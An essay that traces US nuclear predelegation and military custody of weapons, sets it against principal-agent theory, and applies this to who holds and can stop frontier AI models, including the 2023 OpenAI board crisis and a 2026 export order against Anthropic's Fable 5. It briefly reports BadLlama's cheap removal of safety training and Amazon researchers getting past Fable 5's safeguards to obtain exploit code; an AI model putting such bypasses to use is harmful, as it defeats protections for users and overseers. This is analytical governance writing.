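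Eisenhower was still uneasy in December. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether a commander would decide to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want turned into a major war. His advisers told him that the instructions also covered non-nuclear attacks that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Eisenhower kept the draft for further study.

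Earlier in the same meeting, he had approved a plan to disperse more weapons, while remarking that he felt control over them was decreasing. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that dispersal reduced control, but said that weapons stored elsewhere might not arrive in time.

The Joint Chiefs' instructions to the heads of SAC, the European Command and the Atlantic Command followed in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Parts of them are still classified. The main provisions are clear from the documents that Burr published and from a summary that the White House prepared in 1964, which the National Security Archive describes:

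| Situation | What a commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approaching the United States, or submarines about to fire on it | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas without consulting the president |
| A major attack on American forces overseas, with no time to get a decision from the president | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |
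| A nuclear attack on the United States, with the president and his successors out of reach | Order retaliation, including SAC's attack on the Soviet Union |

Except in the defensive cases, a commander had to make every effort to reach the president, as long as doing so did not endanger his command. The authority did not cover minor incidents, and it lasted only until he could communicate with the president or a successor. It was still broad. Burr reads the instructions as allowing the European commander to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons alone.

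Eisenhower also insisted that commanders not pass the authority down without specific presidential approval. But Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the time, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, had extended his authority to the next level of command. Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of most days, and ships and bases in the western Pacific regularly lost contact with Hawaii. If Felt did this without approval, he took much more discretion than Eisenhower meant to give him. But Ellsberg was writing more than fifty years later, and parts of the instructions remain secret, so it is hard to be sure.

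### Why it stayed secret, and what Kennedy's advisers found

Dulles gave the original reason for secrecy. He thought the president's personal control over nuclear weapons was a great political advantage. He also expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then demand restrictions on the weapons or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by limiting the instructions to six or seven top commanders, each of whom would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

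When John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him about these "decisions-in-advance". Bundy wrote that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, came to dislike them too. In January 1963 he told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. The National Security Archive suggests that the Cuban crisis may have influenced him, because the Air Force had blundered by test-firing an intercontinental missile at the height of the tensions. McNamara worried that a commander would make an honest mistake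 while acting within his instructions, which is harder to guard against than disobedience. Yet in March 1964 he recommended an updated version, "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, to President Lyndon Johnson, who approved it.

Later that year Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the presidential election, raised the subject publicly, and Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. The historian David Rosenberg referred to predelegation in print in 1983, but the National Security Archive obtained the first substantial documents only in 1998 and the text of Eisenhower's instructions in 2001. According to Burr, the Defense Department's representative on the declassification panel apparently objected to releasing the full text because some passages related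 to current war plans.

### Commanders who accepted a refusal

There is no known case of American forces using a nuclear weapon without authority. The commanders did not take predelegated authority for themselves either. Eisenhower asked for predelegation, spent years tightening the wording and could have withdrawn it at any time, as could Kennedy and Johnson. Predelegation did depend on possession, in that permission to use a weapon at short notice is of little use to a commander who must first get the weapon from someone else.

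Commanders did press for more than presidents would allow. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, LeMay commanded the Air Force in Europe. He and an Army general, Arthur Trudeau, planned to send a military column up the motorway to the city. If Trudeau decided that he was at war, LeMay's aircraft would attack the Soviet airfields. They sent the plan up the chain of command, but Washington rejected it, and LeMay ran the airlift instead. In 1984 he still thought the plan would have worked.

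When the Korean War began, General Curtis LeMay unofficially asked the Pentagon to let SAC burn some North Korean towns, and it refused. That September, General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, lost his post after publicly arguing for a preventive strike on the Soviet Union. The Air Force's own chief of staff removed him the day after Truman rejected the idea on the radio.

These episodes date from a time when the military had no complete bombs of its own, so they are mainly evidence about habits of obedience. The summer of 1958 is a better test, since by then the armed forces held more than half the stockpile. According to The New York Sun, Eisenhower overruled some of his commanders and ordered them not to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait. There was no nuclear attack. On this occasion Eisenhower had de facto control as well as legal authority,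 even though the commanders had the weapons.

He was also alive and in touch with his forces, as every president has been when nuclear use was considered. No SAC commander has ever been left with loaded bombers and no orders after an attack on Washington. The absence of unauthorised use is therefore strong evidence about crises in which the president can still give orders, but almost no evidence about the case LeMay had in mind.

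Between 1949 and 1960, SAC commanders gained legal authority as well as custody of the weapons. In 1949 a commander who retaliated for a nuclear attack because he could not reach the president would have been acting without authority, and he would first have had to get the bombs from the AEC. In 1960 he already had the weapons, and written instructions from the president allowed him to retaliate in that situation.

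## Why operators gain real authority, and what limits it

Strategic Air Command wrote the war plan before the armed forces had any complete bombs, because its officers knew the aircraft, the crews and the routes better than anyone in Washington. This kind of influence does not depend on possession and can arise wherever people in charge rely on others to do the work. One long-standing view is that it can only grow.

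### Officials and their political masters

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes the core of his model as a disciplined, professional body of public servants who work in a hierarchy, follow impersonal rules and earn their posts on merit.

Formally, such officials have little power. In Weber's chapter on bureaucracy (1968 translation), higher offices supervise lower ones, and officials do not own the money and equipment they use. But they work full time after long training, and they keep the files. Weber considered even knowledge of an office's rules to be technical expertise. He compared a political master facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, and thought officials protected their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret.

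Beetham's *Bureaucracy* (1997) quotes Weber's remark that the "dictatorship of the official is on the advance". Weber's reason was that only a bureaucracy could handle the complex administrative work of a mass industrial society. General Catton gave much the same reason for SAC's control of planning.

Weber did not quite claim that officials must end up in charge. He pointed out that being indispensable does not give people power, since slaves did indispensable work in slave societies. He also thought appointed officials were easier to direct than elected ones, whose careers do not depend mainly on their superiors. And he described one way for a ruler to get around his officials. In the Persia of Weber's day, telegraph officials had orders to report provincial events directly to the Shah, bypassing the local authorities. The Shah still needed officials, but he had a second source of news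 about what the local authorities were doing.

### A model of who really decides

Weber does not specify how much control a superior loses, or when. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a simple mathematical model of this loss of control in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide "formal authority," which corresponds to legal authority in the nuclear case, and effective control over decisions "real authority."

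In the model a principal, such as a company's board, employs an agent to look into several possible projects and carry one out. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would turn out very badly. The principal and the agent each try to learn how the projects would turn out. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can improve the odds by working harder. The principal has the formal authority, so there are three possible outcomes:

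1. The principal learns the facts and picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. This happens with probability E.
2. The principal learns nothing but the agent does. He recommends the project he likes best, and she accepts it. This happens with probability (1−E)e.
3. Neither learns anything, and they do nothing. This happens with probability (1−E)(1−e).

In the second case the agent has real authority but no formal authority. The principal accepts his proposal because choosing a project without information about it could be disastrous and doing nothing earns her nothing, while his favourite project benefits her on average.

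Suppose E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The agent's choice then prevails 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If the principal studies the projects more closely and raises E to 0.6, the agent's share falls to 36 percent (0.4 × 0.9).

But the agent would probably work less hard. He investigates in the hope of getting his favourite project through, and he can do that only when the principal knows too little to overrule him. In the model, he works until the marginal cost of effort equals (1−E)b, where b is his gain from that project. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 halves this reward for extra effort. Aghion and Tirole do not assume a particular cost function, but if marginal cost is proportional to e, then e also halves, to 0.45.

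| | Loose oversight (E = 0.2, e = 0.9) | Closer oversight, same effort (E = 0.6, e = 0.9) | Closer oversight, less effort (E = 0.6, e = 0.45) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Principal decides | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent decides | 72% | 36% | 18% |
| Nothing gets done | 8% | 4% | 22% |

Closer oversight helps the principal when the agent's aims are very different from hers, but it can leave her worse off when their aims are similar, because the agent puts in less effort. Suppose she learns enough to choose a project with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project and earns B. If only the agent is informed, she accepts the agent's favourite and earns αB on average, where α is close to 1 if they want nearly the same thing. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is EB + (1−E)eαB. Suppose closer oversight raises E from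 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers e from 0.9 to 0.45. Her expected profit then falls from 0.776B to 0.744B if α is 0.8, but rises from 0.56B to 0.69B if α is 0.5.

Other conditions also increase the agent's real authority while the principal keeps the formal right to decide. A principal with many agents has less attention for each. Aghion and Tirole find that she always does best to take on more agents than would be profitable if their behaviour stayed the same, because being overloaded makes her promise not to interfere credible. Urgency has a similar effect, since a principal who loses money by waiting will check a proposal briefly or not at all. An agent might therefore submit a proposal late if he expects her to dislike it, although she might take the lateness as a warning. If their aims differ enough, he might also withhold information that would help her investigate.

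These results fit SAC's control of the war plan well. But a president could always choose not to use the weapons. Eisenhower did not need to understand SAC's target lists to rule out nuclear attacks on China in 1958. In the model, an uninformed principal accepts proposals only because they are likely to do her some good, and she would refuse them all if she expected harm. So expertise seems to give operators more influence over how something is done than over whether it is done, provided that refusing would do the principal little harm. After a nuclear attack on the United States, refusing would have looked much more harmful.

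Outsiders also have difficulty telling who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior who rarely overrules her subordinates may be deliberately building a reputation for intervening only on important matters, rather than approving proposals she doesn't understand. Subordinates may also avoid proposing things they expect her to reject, so how often she overrules them can be a misleading measure of her authority. Presidents who left the choice of targets to SAC may have given up control of the plan, or they may have judged that other decisions mattered more.

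The model also assumes that the agent gives way when the principal overrules him. That assumption is reasonable for a division manager making a budget request, but an agent who has a weapon might act without asking.

### Always and never

Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of American nuclear custody, distinguishes the president, who has the legal authority, from senior officers with permission to act without him and from junior officers who physically control the weapons.

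Feaver's central idea is the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered, and never to go off without an order. They want to prevent accidents, use by officers who defy the chain of command for their own ends, and use by commanders who fire without permission because they are about to lose a battle. Measures that serve one goal tend to harm the other. A lock that opens only with the president's code would stop a rogue commander, but it would also disarm a loyal one if an attack killed the president.

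Political leaders keep the ability to launch under assertive control, while commanders in the field have it under delegative control. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, treats these as the two ends of a spectrum and lists signs of each. Assertive states store warheads apart from missiles and aircraft, fit more technical locks and write detailed crisis procedures. Delegative states keep weapons assembled, use fewer locks and leave more to the commander's discretion. If communications fail, commanders under delegative control can still fire, but weapons under strict assertive control stay unused.

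Time pressure favours delegation because approval from the centre takes time, and an enemy may be able to block it. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, identify three features of nuclear war that led presidents to consider predelegation: attacks could come fast, they could come by surprise, and only certain groups had the training to respond. They also explain why predelegation is risky. For it to work, a commander must be able to issue an order that his subordinates will accept as genuine when the president is dead, so he could also make an unauthorised order look genuine.

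Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, argues that all states eventually give operators the physical ability to use nuclear weapons, whatever their rules say about authority, but do so at different times. The United States did it in peacetime. For much of the early Cold War, bomber crews on airborne alert were physically able to drop their bombs, and missile submarine crews could fire even if they had lost contact with Washington. Narang thinks Pakistan probably keeps central control in peacetime and would give it up early in a crisis, while China seems to wait until deep into a war, perhaps until after a nuclear attack.

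If Narang is right, the claim that operators inevitably gain control is true in a weak sense, because whoever fires a weapon must at some point be able to fire it. But a leader who hands over this ability in the last hours of a war gives up far less control than one who hands it over for decades.

States can also take control back. *Guarding the Guardians* traces a breach in assertive control from 1950, a change to delegative control between 1953 and 1958, and a resurgence of assertive control between 1959 and 1962. In 1959 Eisenhower ordered another large transfer of weapons and the Joint Chiefs issued the predelegation instructions, but in 1960 the government ended the automatic emergency transfers. The armed forces could gain custody while the centre regained control in other ways. According to Feaver and Geers, the United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke at least some of the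 advance permissions dating from the 1950s, but nobody has said publicly whether any remain.

Urgent threats may matter less than Feaver supposed. He expected states to delegate more when they faced severe threats, and also when civilians and the military had stable relations, because leaders could then trust the officers. Arceneaux tested both expectations on India and Pakistan. India has had no attempted coup since independence, yet its civilians keep most of the warheads, stored separately from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. Pakistan has spent much of its nuclear history under military rule, and Arceneaux classifies its system as strongly delegative. Threat and vulnerability predicted the difference only weakly.

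Evidence from two countries with secretive nuclear programmes is not conclusive, and Narang's view of Pakistan in peacetime differs from Arceneaux's. But Arceneaux plausibly argues that armed forces that already intervene in politics can write the rules for nuclear weapons to suit themselves. If so, the Pakistani military's control over nuclear weapons came partly from political power it held before Pakistan had them.

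### Monitoring and punishment

Feaver's later book, *Armed Servants* (2003), treats civilian leaders as principals and officers as agents, whose obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. In Feaver's terms, officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they do not. Civilians choose how closely to watch officers, and *Civilian Rumsfeld* by Ashbrook explains that they tend to watch less closely when watching is more burdensome.

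This is consistent with Aghion and Tirole's result that closer oversight can weaken an agent's effort, because they limit that result to cases in which nobody knows in advance what the right decision is. When both sides already know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax fraud, more checking improves behaviour. Dropping a nuclear bomb without orders is clearly wrong, so a president could guard against it as strictly as he liked without discouraging useful work. The right choice of targets was less clear, and if Washington had rewritten SAC's plan every month, SAC's officers might have put less effort into it.

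Leaders do not always punish insubordination, even when they have the formal right to dismiss someone. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two generals they consider clearly insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied Truman during the Korean War, and in 1992 and 1993 Colin Powell blocked Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951, within a week of telling Gordon Dean that the military would get its first complete bombs, but Powell kept his post.

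Fear of punishment cannot explain all obedience. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of the armed services to Feaver's theory, and Catton's faith in SAC's "absolutely inviolable" procedures suggests that such a culture existed there. It is hard to say how much this culture contributed to obedience, because an officer who fears dismissal will usually behave the same way as one who believes in civilian control. They might behave differently if nobody were left to punish them. General LeMay described that situation, but it has never arisen.

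Better monitoring may also shift the dispute to another decision. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect that officers who lose autonomy under closer monitoring will bargain more over how many forces the president commits to a crisis.

### Conditions that strengthen operators

The claim that operators inevitably end up in control treats their advantages as permanent. Four conditions do most to strengthen operators, and each of them changed during the 1950s or differed between one part of the nuclear system and another:

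- **Scarce expertise.** Operators are strong when nobody else can do or judge their work. Norris Bradbury's case for civilian custody rested on this, and it lost its force once soldiers had learned to maintain the bombs. SAC's expertise in planning lasted longer because no other organisation had its crews. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from a Washington research institute, regards civilian control as precarious even today because of the concessions that presidents might make to military expertise.
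- **Urgency.** When there is no time to ask or to check, the person on the spot decides. The growing danger of a surprise attack strengthened the case both for military custody and for predelegation.
- **Costly monitoring.** The AEC had too few people to supervise the soldiers who did most of the work at its storage sites.
- **No replacement.** A principal who cannot do without an operator has little to threaten it with. Presidents could replace a SAC commander, but they had no second bomber force of that size. A customer of an AI company is in a better position if another developer or cloud provider can do the same job.

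The AEC's history shows that operators don't inevitably keep their authority. In 1947 the AEC had the bombs, legal custody and most of the skill needed to look after them, yet by 1959 it had lost most of the stockpile to the military. Soldiers were arguably the real operators by 1950, since they did most of the daily work. If so, the AEC lost that role because it let them learn the job. A president or another agency can replace any operator in the same way if there is time to train a substitute.

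### Conditions that restore the formal authority

A second source of expertise directly reduces the operator's advantage, which the model represents as an increase in E. Once the joint planning staff had taken over targeting, SAC was no longer the only organisation that knew the plan. This probably made SAC's choices easier to question, although the first national war plan was not restrained.

A superior can also gain time by letting operators begin a task without letting them finish it. Aghion and Tirole describe what they call contingent delegation, in which the agent starts work without approval and the principal can stop it later at some cost. The principal will stop it only if the likely loss from continuing is large. SAC's positive control was similar, since crews already in the air had to wait for a second order before attacking. The arrangement suits actions that people can reverse,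 such as sending out a bomber, but not irreversible ones such as dropping a bomb.

*The arsenal and the ballot box* argues that nuclear wars are too fast and destructive for anyone to control adequately. That may well be true once a war has begun, but governments have years beforehand to decide who can fire, what the plan contains and which steps need a second order.

Monitoring is easier when the principal only has to look for a few clear violations, or when outside inspectors report to her independently, as the telegraph officials did to the Shah. She must also be willing to punish what they find. Removing an officer who oversteps works best when someone else can take his place. The Air Force easily replaced General Anderson as head of its war college. A principal who holds back an essential part depends much less on catching violations, because the operator cannot act without her. The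 AEC had that power through its control of the nuclear capsules, until the military received complete weapons.

A superior who grants permission can usually withdraw it. *Informal Authority In Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) goes further and argues that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority never leaves the top. This fits predelegation while the president was alive and in touch with his forces, because he could withdraw the permission. It does not fit the emergency for which Eisenhower wrote the instructions. If Washington had been destroyed, nobody could have overruled SAC's commander, and he would have had de facto control even without Eisenhower's permission, if his crews obeyed him.

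## Who holds and runs a frontier AI system

A SAC commander cut off from Washington would have had bombs, aircraft and crews under a single command. Several companies often hold the equivalent parts of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, and controlling one part does not give a company control of the rest.

### The parts of a running model

Six parts matter most:

1. The weights come first, and a busy service keeps copies of them on many machines at once.
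2. The chips and the data centre run the model, and the owner of the building can cut the power without knowing anything about the model inside it.
3. Credentials are the passwords, cryptographic keys and permissions that let particular people and programs read the weights, log in to the machines or send the model requests. Someone with the right credentials may be able to take a copy from another continent.
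4. The update channel is the route by which changes reach the running model, often for every user overnight.
5. The usage logs record what users ask and what the model answers. Without them, a developer cannot tell what a customer is doing with the model.
6. The off switch is usually a set of procedures. Staff can revoke credentials, shut down the programs that serve the model or disconnect the machines, and they have to do this wherever a copy is running.

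A developer that serves its own model controls most of these parts, though often on rented machines. Cloud hosting can divide them differently. According to Amazon's guide to data protection in Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models, the developer delivers the model to Amazon, which copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team runs. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it can't see the logs or customers' requests.

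| | Developer serves the model | Cloud provider hosts it for a customer | Developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Developer's authorised staff | Developer and cloud provider, but not the customer | Anyone |
| Run | Developer, at users' request | Cloud provider, at the customer's request | Anyone with enough chips |
| Change | Developer | Developer supplies new versions and the provider installs them | Anyone, but only their own copy |
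| Observe | Developer; each user sees only their own use | Customer, and the provider as far as the contract allows | Whoever runs each copy |
| Stop | Developer, or the owner of the data centre | Cloud provider, or the developer if the contract lets it withdraw the model | Each holder for their own copy, nobody for all of them |

Contracts vary, so the middle column describes only a typical arrangement. That arrangement somewhat resembles the one at Site Baker, although the soldiers there learned enough that they no longer needed the civilian custodians. A cloud company's staff learn how to run a model by hosting it, but they probably don't learn much about how to train its successor.

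A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly everything in the table, including the trained restrictions. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's published models for less than $200. A licence may forbid this, but the developer cannot technically prevent it.

The table leaves out governments because they usually cannot do any of these things directly and must act through someone who can.

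### Staff access to the weights

"The developer" in the table is also a simplification, since only some of its employees can reach the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of protection, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) used RAND's scale and recommended levels two to four, depending on what a model could do. These recommendations were for future models, so they are poor evidence of how well Google guards its current ones.

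*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems where the weights were stored, which works because the file is so large. If the weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, a thief would need just over nine days to get them out at ten million bits per second, and about three months at one million. A written answer is much smaller, so the limit can slow a theft far more than it slows the service.

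Anthropic designed these measures to stop most criminals and corporate spies. It did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated attackers, and a change to its safety policy that month also excluded "sophisticated insiders", including people with lasting access to systems that process the weights. These people are the operators, and they might include many technical staff. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, published that August, describes a similar mix of access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, along with a programme to detect disloyal insiders.

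Such descriptions list kinds of control but not how many people can reach the weights, which would be better evidence of who has possession. Even perfect security of this sort would only keep the weights inside the company. If the staff and the board disagreed about what to do with a model, a rule that two employees must approve access would not help the board, because the employees would side with the staff.

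### The OpenAI board and its staff

The board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was in roughly that position in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. They had the right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and on Friday 17 November four of the six directors did so. The company's stated reason, in *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The directors also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

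Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to much of its technology. By Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might join them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with Adam D'Angelo the only one of the four to keep his seat.

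OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it did not have the people to run the company afterwards. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. They appointed two interim chief executives in three days, but neither could have kept the models running and improving for long with a few dozen staff and another company's machines.

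The directors were also badly informed. Helen Toner, another of the four, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board was a principal with a low chance of learning the facts. It still overruled its agent, and in their model the agent then gives way. OpenAI's staff didn't have to, because another company was offering them jobs and chips. A bomber crew that disliked a president's decision could not take its skills to a rival that had bombers.

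It is hard to say how much of this was loyalty to Altman. Employees were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his departure put the sale at risk. Nobody found out how many would have left. The outgoing directors did win something, since Altman stayed off the board until March 2024 and agreed to the review. But they lost within five days, even though nobody seriously denied their right to remove him.

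### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government was much less involved in running Anthropic's models than OpenAI's directors were in running OpenAI's, but it got what it wanted the same evening.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they shared the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

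At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

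The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security reports that the department had fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This was the first known use of such a letter against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

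Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on for the order. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's letter gave that danger as the reason for the order, according to Reuters, which saw a copy.

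Both grounds are open to serious objections. The regulation concerns particular users in particular countries, but the order covered foreigners everywhere. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a request and receives an answer without seeing the weights. The department had told industry in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software on a remote computer was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

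The department's best reply is probably that rivals can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the essay in the Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that computers run. That is laborious but possible, yet the export rules do not count giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably releases the technology.

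A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic had already complied, while saying that it disagreed (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). It had good reason not to wait for a judge, because its leaders live and work in the United States and individuals who wilfully violate the 2018 act can go to prison for up to twenty years. The order therefore stopped the model before anyone had established that the order was lawful.

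#### Amazon's part in it

Amazon was a partner in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme and one of the cloud companies through which customers used Anthropic's models. At least part of the government's information also came from Amazon. Anthropic says that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials learned of the researchers' report, and the order followed.

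Accounts differ on how directly companies' warnings led to the government's decision. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions warnings from Amazon and other companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler would not confirm this to Congress and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He referred questions about that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within his department.

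Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. It reported that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. It also said that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's experts may have been less worried than the order implied, but this account of their opinion comes from the company whose safeguards they tested.

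The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* takes the episode as a sign that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI. That seems a little strong here, since Anthropic describes suspending access itself, and nothing it published suggests that Amazon cut the model off first. Like the Shah's telegraph officials, Amazon gave the government a second source of information, in this case a technical opinion from outside the developer. A cloud company could also withdraw a model on its own initiative, and the label would fit that case better.

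#### How the restriction ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations (more than 100, according to Semafor) and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter changed nothing for Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, which had lasted eighteen days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable access there.

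Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, working closely with the government. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers and a significant amount of computing power. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

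By putting pressure on the people who ran the model, the government stopped a system it did not possess and gained some influence over how it changed before it came back. Anthropic still made the practical decisions. Commerce had asked for a ban on access by foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Only Anthropic could build the new classifier, and the government had to decide whether it was good enough.

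*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from early 2025, predicted something close to this. The essay, which claimed no legal expertise, predicted that existing export laws would let officials threaten developers without nationalising them, and that a company would be foolish to reply "see you in court". Anthropic's compliance fits that prediction. The essay also warned that governments would find it much harder to stop the software from spreading, and Fable 5 illustrates this. Kimi K2.7 is one of the models that Anthropic says could repeat the demonstration. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier models in that series, and a letter to Anthropic could not affect those copies.

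### Access before release under the June order

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to make dealings of this kind voluntary. The text, which is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a procedure with three elements:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks.
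2. If it does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who will have early access.

The draft would have asked for up to 90 days. Companies objected that this would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The final order does not specify whether "access" means a copy of the weights or a connection to the developer's machines. Officials could test the model over a connection while the developer kept sole possession. If they received a copy, they would possess the model too, and the developer would depend on their promises about how they used it.

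The order also states that nothing in its section on these reviews authorises a compulsory licence for releasing new models. But that limit applies only to that section. Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export control law, which the order did not change. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for review now knows that the government has another way to stop the release.

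OpenAI was in this position within weeks. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step, and Axios reports that it considered such reviews unsustainable. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described GPT-5.6 as waiting for government approval.

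CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials completed the framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The events of June support this but do not prove it. To test the claim, a frontier developer would have to release a covered model without offering it for review, and nobody outside the government can say what would happen then.

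### Who has the four powers today

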